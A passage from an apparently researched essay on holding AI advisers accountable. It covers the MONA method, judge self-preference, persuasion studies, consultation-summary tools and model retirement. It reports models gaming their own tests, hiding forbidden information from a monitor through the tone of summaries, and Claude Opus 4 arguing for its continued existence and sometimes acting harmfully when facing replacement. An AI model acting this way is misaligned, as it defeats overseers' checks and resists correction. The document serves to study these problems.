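Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue against using hindsight to train very capable systems. They worry that such a system could learn a plan that produces good results on paper by means its overseers would reject if they understood them. Their method's full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of steps, and training credits each step with the rewards that come after it. MONA leaves out the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion. Ignoring any discount for delay, the credit for step i is

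ordinary training: r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

MONA: r(i) + a(i)

where r(i) is the immediate reward for the step, T is the last step, and a(i) is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step led to. A system can still learn a long plan this way, but it gains nothing from preparing a trick whose purpose the overseer cannot see.

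In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Part of its reward depended on passing its own tests, so it was like an adviser that helps set the standard for judging its advice. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written.

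In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model checked the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and as worrying for an English one. With MONA, nationality made no difference to the decisions.

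Farquhar and colleagues then kept MONA but let the overseer's approval depend on a simulated result. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The model soon began hiding nationality in the summary's tone again. They present this as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and criticise Liang and colleagues' method on these grounds.

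Both groups make a good point, but about different problems. In the shopping experiment, false promises harmed the simulated customers, and hindsight feedback exposed those promises. The loan experiment involved no false promises. The decisions were right according to the data, but the system reached them by a forbidden method. Keeping the summary away from whatever calculated the result would not have helped, because the decision-maker still had to read the summary, just as a customer has to read the advice. Hindsight feedback can therefore discourage an adviser from overselling an option while still rewarding it for steering the decision by hidden means.

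A system trained with MONA will almost always get less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, as in the loan experiment, but some may have come from good ideas that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game developed, so an overseer judging it in advance would probably not have approved. For this reason, and because developers could still catch most cheating by other means, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

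This drawback is especially serious for governments, which consult experts because they cannot judge the plans themselves. An overseer could ask a research team or a prediction market to judge each step, but would then have to trust their judgment instead. In the loan experiment, for example, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing the reason for their prediction.

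MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. An adviser can still gain approval by telling overseers what they want to hear, which is close to the problem that hindsight feedback addresses. A developer might want to use both methods, but the loan experiment shows that basing approval on simulated results can bring back the hidden tricks that MONA is meant to prevent.

In the MONA experiments that worked best, the overseer's judgement was at least roughly right. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when approval comes from a model that had to learn what to approve. The setting is a simple game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. In the original team's data, agents with ordinary training cheated this way 91.5%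 of the time. Agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated, and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that can barely play the game has little chance to cheat, so it is still unclear whether learned approval would stop a competent agent from cheating.

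### From shopping to decisions that take decades

These experiments cover very short periods. In the shopping task, the simulated result was already a fact when the customer asked. But whether a floodwall will hold depends on future storms and on decades of budgets and repairs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. The MONA experiments with language models had only two steps, and the original camera game had at most 50. When Williams and colleagues tried training models over as many as ten steps, the process was too unstable to show whether using more steps made manipulation worse.

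A mathematical result in *RLHS* gives an idea of how far ahead a simulation would have to look. Suppose that a rater compares two advisers using only the results from the start to period N. Liang and colleagues prove that the difference the rater sees can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in one period, and γ is the weight on each period relative to the one before. As a share of the largest difference there could be between two advisers, this is γ^(N+1). If results lose 3% of their weight each year, γ is 0.97, and a rater who sees the first five years could still be missing 86% of that largest difference. It would take 76 years of results to bring the figure below 10%.

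That is the worst case, and for most decisions, results from the early years give some indication of later ones. But, as with the French loans, scoring only the first five years would favour options whose downsides start in the sixth. A longer simulation would include those downsides, but the later years are the hardest to simulate accurately.

There is little evidence yet that simulations improve judgements about policy. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates how people will react to changes in products and policies. Its developers had four AI models judge the same past decisions with and without the simulated reactions. They said in advance that they would count the simulation as helpful if it raised accuracy by an average of at least 6 percentage points and helped in more cases than it harmed for most of the models. The simulation did not meet that standard, but it helped most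 when the models could infer little from the title of the decision, which is mildly encouraging for unfamiliar policies.

Developers can avoid simulation by waiting for real results. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained language models on forecasts of real events after the outcomes were known, which made the models more accurate and better calibrated. *FutureWorld* (2026) does the same with live questions. An AI agent searches for information and gives a probability, and the system calculates the reward once the outcome is known. This works well for forecasts because the outcome does not depend on the model, and every forecast on a question can be compared with the same event. Advice is harder to score because it changes what happens. Waiting also limits training to questions that resolve fairly soon.

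## Evidence on AI systems that report and judge results

While a principal waits for a slow result, someone has to keep the record that the principal will use to judge the advice. An AI adviser that keeps this record can influence the verdict by measuring what happened, grading the advice, or persuading people of what the results mean. Researchers have tested AI systems at all three, though mostly on tasks other than judging old policy advice.

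### Measuring what happened

A government might ask an AI system to read years of inspection reports and score how well a floodwall is holding up. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested whether scores like this change when the model knows what they are for. For each month from January 2022 to December 2024, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the latest transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls with investors and rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. The model did this with two prompts, which were identical except that one included a sentence that disclosed that the score would later help to predict the company's stock return for that month.

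The transcript was the same either way, so the extra sentence should have made no difference. To test this, Cao and colleagues ranked the companies by score each month and subtracted the average return of the bottom fifth from that of the top fifth. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended on 1 October 2023, so it could have learned how the shares performed before then but not afterwards.

| Monthly return gap between top and bottom fifths | Before the training data ended | Afterwards |
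|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosed the purpose | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Prompt did not disclose it | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 0.483 | 0.030 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the model adjusted its scores using what it had learned about later events. If knowing the purpose had only made the model read more carefully, the advantage should have continued after the training data ended. The two periods last only 21 and 15 months, and the change between them is barely statistically significant at the 5% level. But the same pattern appeared when the model scored competitive pressure to help predict earnings, and when Google's Gemini 2.5 scored sentiment.

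GPT-5's scores for First Republic Bank for April 2023 show how this can happen. When the prompt included a sentence disclosing the purpose, GPT-5 mentioned in its written reasoning that the bank failed on 1 May, which nobody on the earnings call could have known, and gave a score of −0.55. Without that sentence, it kept to the call transcript and gave 0.3.

Omitting the purpose from the prompt does not always hide it. In another test, the prompt did not mention the purpose, but an earlier exchange in the same conversation discussed whether sentiment scores predict stock returns. This hint distorted the scores about as much as stating the purpose outright. Cao and colleagues also told the model the purpose and then asked it to check its own score for hindsight and correct it, which reduced the distortion by about 45%.

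A principal who asks a model to judge old advice runs a risk, because the model's training data will often include the outcome. Suppose a legislature asks a model to read engineering documents from 1985 and score how careful the New Orleans floodwall designers were, given what they knew. The training data almost certainly covers Hurricane Katrina. If the prompt indicated that the legislature wanted to explain the flood, the model might score the designers more harshly, which would make a careful but unlucky engineer look careless. The experiment did not test whether a model would also shift its scores to protect its own record.

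Other research suggests caution even when AI measurements agree with people's. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) points out that a model can match human ratings by picking up surface features that happen to correlate with what is being measured, and that rewording a prompt can reverse the result. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared AI scores of classroom teaching with expert observers' ratings and with estimates of how much pupils had learned. It found that models can agree strongly with one another and still fail to match the outcomes that schools care about.

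### Grading a model's own work

Developers routinely use language models to grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive, and a model may also have to grade its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues studied *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by people or other models. The term does not imply that the model has any idea of itself, and a model can prefer its own text without recognising it as its own.

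A model might favour its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explained much of the self-preference of capable models. But stronger models, though wrong less often, were more biased towards their own answers when those answers were wrong.

An AI judge that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it, so choosing its own wrong answer does not necessarily show self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured. Earlier work had therefore found self-preference in too many examples but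 had not greatly overstated the total amount.

Clear criteria do not remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a computer program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They took the requirements that answers had failed and counted how often each judge wrongly marked them as met. They then calculated

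self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers / error rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding tasks, most of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It therefore rarely made this mistake, but it was far more likely to make it about its own code. A principal who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen GPT-5, the judge with the strongest bias.

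The bias varies a good deal between models and tasks. When the programs checked whether texts had followed instructions, only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points, but Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly than others'. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong self-preference among the leading models it used as judges. In the 2025 research, models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict showed less harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the instruction-following tasks.

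An AI adviser that also carries out its advice may have to report on actions it has just taken. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate actions they believe they took as safer and more correct than the same actions presented neutrally.

### Whether a different model makes an independent judge

The obvious remedy is to have another model do the grading, and it helps if that model comes from a different family (a group of related models from the same developer). In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older, freely available models judge pairs of answers from all four families. No judge saw its own text, yet each family's answers did better with the judge from that family than with the others. Answers by Google's Gemma models, for example, got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three. The advantage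 ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families.

Familiarity may partly explain the family advantage. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the advantage by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity caused it. The judges were also unreliable, as swapping the order of the two answers changed which one won in 55.4% of cases.

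A second model from the same family is therefore a weak check. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges on prompts containing misleading cues, such as a claim that an authority favoured one answer. Adding an auditor from the same family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to these cues. An auditor from another family could do better, but the best choice depended on the type of cue.

Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this weakens a panel of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel provides roughly as much independent evidence as

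n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of answers for which the better answer was known.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
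| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second judge would have an 8% chance of being wrong when the first was wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, that chance would be about 60%. A government that asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge a programme, and found that they agreed, would have much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

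Adding the small open models made the panel's errors more independent, because the small models tended to fail on different pairs. But independence helps little if the added judges are often wrong, and the mixed panel's majority vote was no more accurate than that of the three strongest models on these 400 pairs. The mixed panel did best on a second set about safety.

### Persuading people what the results mean

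People can disagree about who was responsible for a result even when the record is accurate. After New Orleans flooded, people blamed the design, construction, maintenance and funding of the city's flood protection. In a dispute like this, an AI system that argues well might affect which explanation people accept.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these experiments, 19 models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model by text for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points out of 100. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained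 a month later.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was prompted to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points. With that combination, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

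The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When prompted to invent information, one model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. An AI adviser could therefore influence a verdict on its own work with carefully selected true facts, and checking those facts would not reveal the selection.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.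 It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Voters or legislators may be no better at noticing falsehoods when an AI system explains a failed programme.

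When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An adviser that argued for a floodwall today would probably have little influence on opinion in 20 years. But the adviser could argue for the wall again just before people judge it at a hearing or election, and an official who consults the system every day would hear the argument repeatedly.

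Both sets of experiments tested opinions on political issues, not verdicts on past advice, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation. Persuasion might have less effect on someone whose house has flooded, because they have direct evidence that a chatbot can't easily explain away. But nobody has direct evidence of whether gates would have kept the house dry, and a long list of plausible facts could well change people's minds about that.

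### Summarising what the public says

Governments have started using AI to process what people tell them. The British government developed a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government case study, estimates that about 500 consultations a year cost about £20 million to analyse. Early tests suggested that Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods.

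Complaints support accountability, as what McCubbins and Schwartz call "fire alarms", only if they reach someone who can act on them. If an AI system summarises the complaints, a minister may see only the summary.

The government has tested how closely Consult agrees with human reviewers, using a measure called F1. In this case, it combines *precision*, the share of the tool's labels that match the reviewers' labels, with *recall*, the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool also found:

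F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consult scored 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures with about 2,000 responses. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a larger exercise for the Independent Water Commission, where human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another. On this measure, Consult agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that, after the Scottish test, the responsible department wanted more evaluation before extending the tool to other departments. According to the government's guidance page *Consult* (2026), there was a waiting list by July 2026, and the government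 planned to make Consult available across departments in 2027.

A high F1 score does not show which comments the tool gets wrong. If a tenth of all comments criticise an existing scheme, and a tool misses all of these but labels the rest correctly, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score over all comments is about 0.95. That is much better than the human reviewers' 0.74, yet the minister would see no criticism of the scheme. Nothing suggests that Consult does this, but a department that wants to learn about its own failures should report accuracy on critical comments separately.

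Other public bodies rely on officials to catch mistakes. The Government Actuary's Department's *Half a million words analysed by AI* describes using ChatGPT to summarise about 50 of the longest responses to a consultation that received almost 120. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes five English planning authorities testing another tool on local plan consultations, with planning officers checking that its summaries properly reflect the responses.

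People may get worse at such checking over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Officials could guard against this by reading and labelling a sample of the original responses before they see the tool's version.

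These tools summarise opinions, often before the government has decided what to do. Their scores provide little evidence about whether an AI system can judge how a policy turned out, which usually requires working out what would have happened without the policy.

### Cheaper checks and independent ones

AI could also make after-the-fact checks much stronger. Brazil's government had to send a team of auditors to every town it examined. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, by contrast, an AI system with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of them, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A legislature could use a similar system to check every factual claim that an agency makes about its results. The system could also read every inspection report as it arrives, which might reveal a weak floodwall years before a storm hits.

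Even a biased or unreliable AI system can be useful for finding problems that nobody had time to look for. If it reports that a wall is cracking, an engineer can inspect the wall. A report that everything is fine is harder to check, so shared errors and self-preference do the most damage there.

Lowering the cost of AI judges does not by itself make their checks more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheaper, faster models with general language models for grading and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors. Because of this overlap, a principal could run a thousand such checks and learn little more than from a few.

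Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. When the judges assess policy, those examples should come from after the models' training data ended, as in tests of AI forecasters. Few long-term policies will have clear results from such a recent period, so the principal may have to use shorter-term results, such as whether a stage of construction met its specification.

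The judges' independence also depends on where their evidence comes from. Three models from different developers may all miss the same omission if they all read the adviser's own account of a project. Della Penna's separation of advice from grading applies here, as it does to hindsight feedback, so the judges need evidence that the adviser did not write, such as readings from a water gauge, a hospital's death records or a survey of residents.

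Some of the money that AI saves could pay for people to check a random sample of its work. If a tool sorts 10,000 public comments and gets 20% wrong, staff who check 400 chosen at random can estimate that error rate to within about 4 percentage points. If 100 of those 400 are complaints, they can estimate the error rate for complaints to within about 8 points, which is precise enough to notice if the tool missorts half of them.

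## When the AI model that gave the advice has been retired

Anyone reviewing old advice will want to question the adviser. An inquiry can usually find an engineer who gave advice, or at least some former colleagues, but the provider of an AI model may have withdrawn it years before the results came in. The inquiry then loses evidence about how the model would have answered other questions, and it is less clear who should face the consequences if the advice was bad.

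### How long models last

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for its Claude models. The version of Claude Opus 4 dated 14 May 2025 was retired 13 months later, on 15 June 2026, after 62 days' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Requests to Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's own service now fail. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, was retired exactly a year after the date in its name.

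OpenAI has kept some models for longer. It plans to shut down the GPT-5 model dated 7 August 2025 after 16 months, on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1 after 21 months, in January 2027.

These lifespans are fairly typical. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, rechecked Siddiqui's census of 22 model retirements by three providers. The models lasted between 3.9 and 40.3 months, with a median of 16.45, and 17 of the 22 lasted less than two years. The census does not include every retirement, and its release dates may differ from the day a model first became available on a particular service.

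A model with the median lifespan could advise on next year's budget and still be in service when that year ended. But it would be retired before a two-year term in the House of Representatives ended, and long before the low rate ended on the French loan described earlier. In the roughly 20 years between the approval of New Orleans's floodwalls and Hurricane Katrina, the Corps of Engineers would have used about 15 such models in succession.

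### A retired model may still exist

A *retired model* is one that its provider no longer serves, so requests to it fail. The provider may still have its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model responds. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, whereas storing the weights is much cheaper.

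A provider can also leave a retired model partly available. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users of its website can still talk to the model and developers can apply for access, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

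A model may also remain available from one company after another has retired it. Ku and Siddiqui note that Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own service on 19 February 2026, but the model stayed on Google Cloud for longer. Investigators who get an error message should therefore ask the provider, and any other company that has hosted the model, before concluding that nobody can run it.

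*Open-weight models*, whose developers let anyone download the weights, are easier to keep, but a customer who relies on someone else to run them can still lose access. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight such models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Another model had returned no usable answers. Sarkar later suspected that the testing software had stopped too soon, but could not check because the host had retired that model too. A government inquiry could easily end up suspecting a cause that it had no way to test.

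### Models that change under the same name

A model still in service can also become poor evidence of how it behaved earlier, because its behavior can change while its provider serves it under the same name. This is called *version drift*. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, looked for version drift by repeating an audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all.

In the audit, each model read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. The founder's profile varied only in name, pronouns and university. Facchini used 36 names to signal gender and origin, and compared graduates of Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua with graduates of three less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each model answered 5,400 requests per pitch. Facchini chose the preference for elite graduates because it was large enough to track over time, and did not assume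 that it was unfair.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Given identical prompts, it still favoured elite graduates, but by €12,966 instead of €16,950. In 2025 it had also favoured founders with French names over those with White American names by 0.30 standard deviations, but that difference had disappeared.

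Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The evidence for a change in any single effect is weaker, because none passed the strictest test, which treated the 36 names as the sample and corrected for the number of comparisons. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the preference for elite graduates was almost the same as in September 2026, which suggests that the earlier change was not just ordinary variation between runs.

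Facchini could not establish why GPT-4.1 changed. OpenAI might have altered how it ran the model or substituted another one. Facchini's software also did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025. The code shows which model it requested, but OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back far enough to confirm it.

Providers sometimes openly use a new model to answer requests for an old one. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its list of changes, but nothing in the responses showed it. A city that never checked the list could have kept recording the wrong model as its adviser.

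Facchini also compared how much notice providers promise with how much they gave.

| Company | Notice it promises for generally available models | Notice for a model in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet, as Claude Fable 5.1 was still in service |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
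| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unclear, as only the removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 was available |

In both cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the company gave less than it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the public contracts guarantees a stable model. Larger customers may have negotiated better terms.

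Even a six-month promise is short compared with how long people rely on an audit. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

### What a replacement can and cannot show

If an inquiry puts the same question to a retired model's replacement, it may get a different answer. Ku and Siddiqui checked this using data that Siddiqui had already collected. The models had each approved or declined the same 50 cases on Groq, a company that runs other developers' models. Groq recommends that users of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B switch to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS reversed 19 of Llama's 50 decisions (38%), declining 18 cases that Llama had approved.

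With only 50 cases, the true rate could be from about 26% to 52%. Ku and Siddiqui made this comparison after the data were in, and the two models had run with different settings. GPT-OSS could write longer answers and was told to use little reasoning. These differences may explain some of the reversals. Random variation is unlikely to explain many of them, because repeating a question to the same model changed its decision in only about 2% of cases.

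Groq's other recommended switch, from a smaller Llama model, reversed 32 of the 50 decisions. That figure is less informative because the old model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have reversed many of them.

A replacement model from the same developer can also make different decisions. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gave 32 invented financial cases to four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The second release's most frequent decision matched the first's in every case, but agreement with the first fell to about 91% in later releases. Every change was towards caution, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The third and fourth releases departed from the first on different cases, so an inquiry could not have used the overall rate to tell which old decisions a newer model would fail to reproduce.

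Han also studied a much simpler system, a logistic regression that scores applications for home-equity credit. The first version was trained on 5,808 past applications and the second on 7,745, with no other change. On 1,937 new applications the two versions were almost equally accurate, but their results differed on 23. The old version gave one applicant a risk score of 0.5580, above the cut-off of 0.55, which led to a denial. The new version gave 0.5488 and referred the application for review.

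An auditor with only the new version could not have reproduced that denial, and the new version would have explained a different decision. Han reproduced the denial exactly with the preserved old version. Han also changed three of the applicant's details one at a time, and each change turned the denial into a referral, which confirmed the stated reasons. Large language models are harder to reproduce than a logistic regression, but the experiment shows that a working copy can let an auditor rerun a decision and test the reasons given for it, which a written record alone cannot.

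Biomedical papers give some idea of how often people will find that the model they need has been retired, because they name the models used. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. For 3,715 of these mentions (42%), the provider had retired the model before publication (256 cases) or would retire it within two years. The findings in these papers may well be correct, but other researchers will find it hard to repeat the work. Wolfrath and colleagues' own study will also be hard to repeat, because they extracted the names with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI will withdraw from its own service in January 2027.

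### Whether retirement punishes anyone

A penalty can discourage bad advice only if bad advice makes the penalty more likely. Providers retire models on a schedule that has little to do with how any city's floodwall turned out. If a model will leave service after 16 months whether its advice was good or bad, retirement is no incentive to give better advice.

Routine retirement of models also makes it harder to choose advisers by their results, because a city that learns after five years that a model gave excellent advice will probably no longer be able to consult it.

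The prospect of replacement can still affect how some models behave. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes acted harmfully when the scenario left no other option. Governments should be wary of relying on this as an incentive, because a model that acts to avoid replacement might give better advice but might also try to hide its failures.

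Late results can still improve future models if a developer uses them in training. For example, a new model trained on a record of which floodwalls failed could get better at recognising weak designs. This would improve later advice without penalising anyone for the earlier advice, but it would work only if someone had kept records connecting the advice to the result.

### Whether the successor is the same adviser

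A retired model's successor may come from the same company and be trained on much of the same data, so it is likely to share some of the retired model's habits.

Facchini's audit supports this for broad tendencies. Models from all five developers favoured elite graduates in all 16 runs on the original pitch. When six models judged six different pitches, the preference was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. But its size varied a good deal, and sometimes it took a different form. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often than others. Yet among founders who received money, the gap in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have thought the new model was fairer.

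Facchini compared four older models with their successors and found differences in every pair. In three pairs, the tests were a year apart, so something other than the change of model might explain part of the difference. Facchini tested the fourth pair, both OpenAI models, on the same day. Their overall patterns differed, but the difference in their preference for elite graduates was not statistically reliable.

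How well a retired model's record predicts its successor's accuracy depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose the old model gave the right yes-or-no advice in 90% of cases and the successor disagrees with it in 38%, the rate that Ku and Siddiqui found for one replacement. If the successor corrected all of the old model's mistakes, it would still make new ones in the other 28% of cases where they disagree, so it would be right at most 72% of the time. If all its disagreements were new mistakes, it would be right only 52% of the time. If the two models disagreed in only 2% of cases, the successor would be right between 88% and 92% of the time.

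Disagreement with the old model is less worrying when that model had a poor record. If it was right 60% of the time and its successor disagreed with it in 38% of cases, the successor could be right anywhere from 22% to 98% of the time, so the old record would be almost useless for judging the new model.

A government can measure this disagreement only while it can still run both models. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the answers before switching. A public body should include the questions it asked for its own past decisions, especially decisions whose results are still years away. With 60 days' notice, it has time to do this if it saved those questions.

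### Who answers for the advice

Penalising the model achieves little, so responsibility has to fall on people and organisations. Facchini notes that scholars usually hold the firm that develops an algorithm responsible for it. But a public body that uses a company's model has to explain decisions made with a system it does not control. Facchini would hold the provider responsible for the model and for what its name refers to, and the public body responsible for relying on a test result that was valid only for a particular date.

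The provider is the closest equivalent of the Corps of Engineers, because it can outlast its models. A city can refuse to buy from a company whose earlier model gave bad advice, or it can add a clawback clause to the contract. But the company can reply that it replaced that model long ago and that the current one would not make the same mistake. The company may well be right, but the city should test the new model on the old case before accepting the reply, because the preference for elite graduates survived so consistently from one generation of models to the next.

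The public body that used the model, known as the *deployer*, decided which questions to ask, what information to supply and how closely to check the answers. Records of these choices do not depend on the provider. An inquiry can ask whether officials knew the model might change, whether they retested it after a change, and whether they sought a second opinion on a decision that would last for decades.

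The official who accepted the advice may also have left by the time it fails, as some of the French politicians who signed structured loans had. A retired model resembles a former official in some ways, but an inquiry can still question the official, who can remember the office's worries at the time and may care about their reputation. A model generally has no memory of advising the city unless someone gives it the saved conversation.

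An inquiry can test a preserved model in ways it can't test a former official. It can give the model the original documents, change one fact, and repeat the question hundreds of times, with no risk that the model has since learned how things turned out. The model's own account of its reasons deserves less weight. Siddiqui tested two Llama models and found that in 38 of 100 sets of repeated runs, the decision stayed the same but the wording of the reasons changed. Different wording can express the same reason, but Ku and Siddiqui still recommend treating such text as model output, without assuming that it explains the decision.

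### What the law keeps

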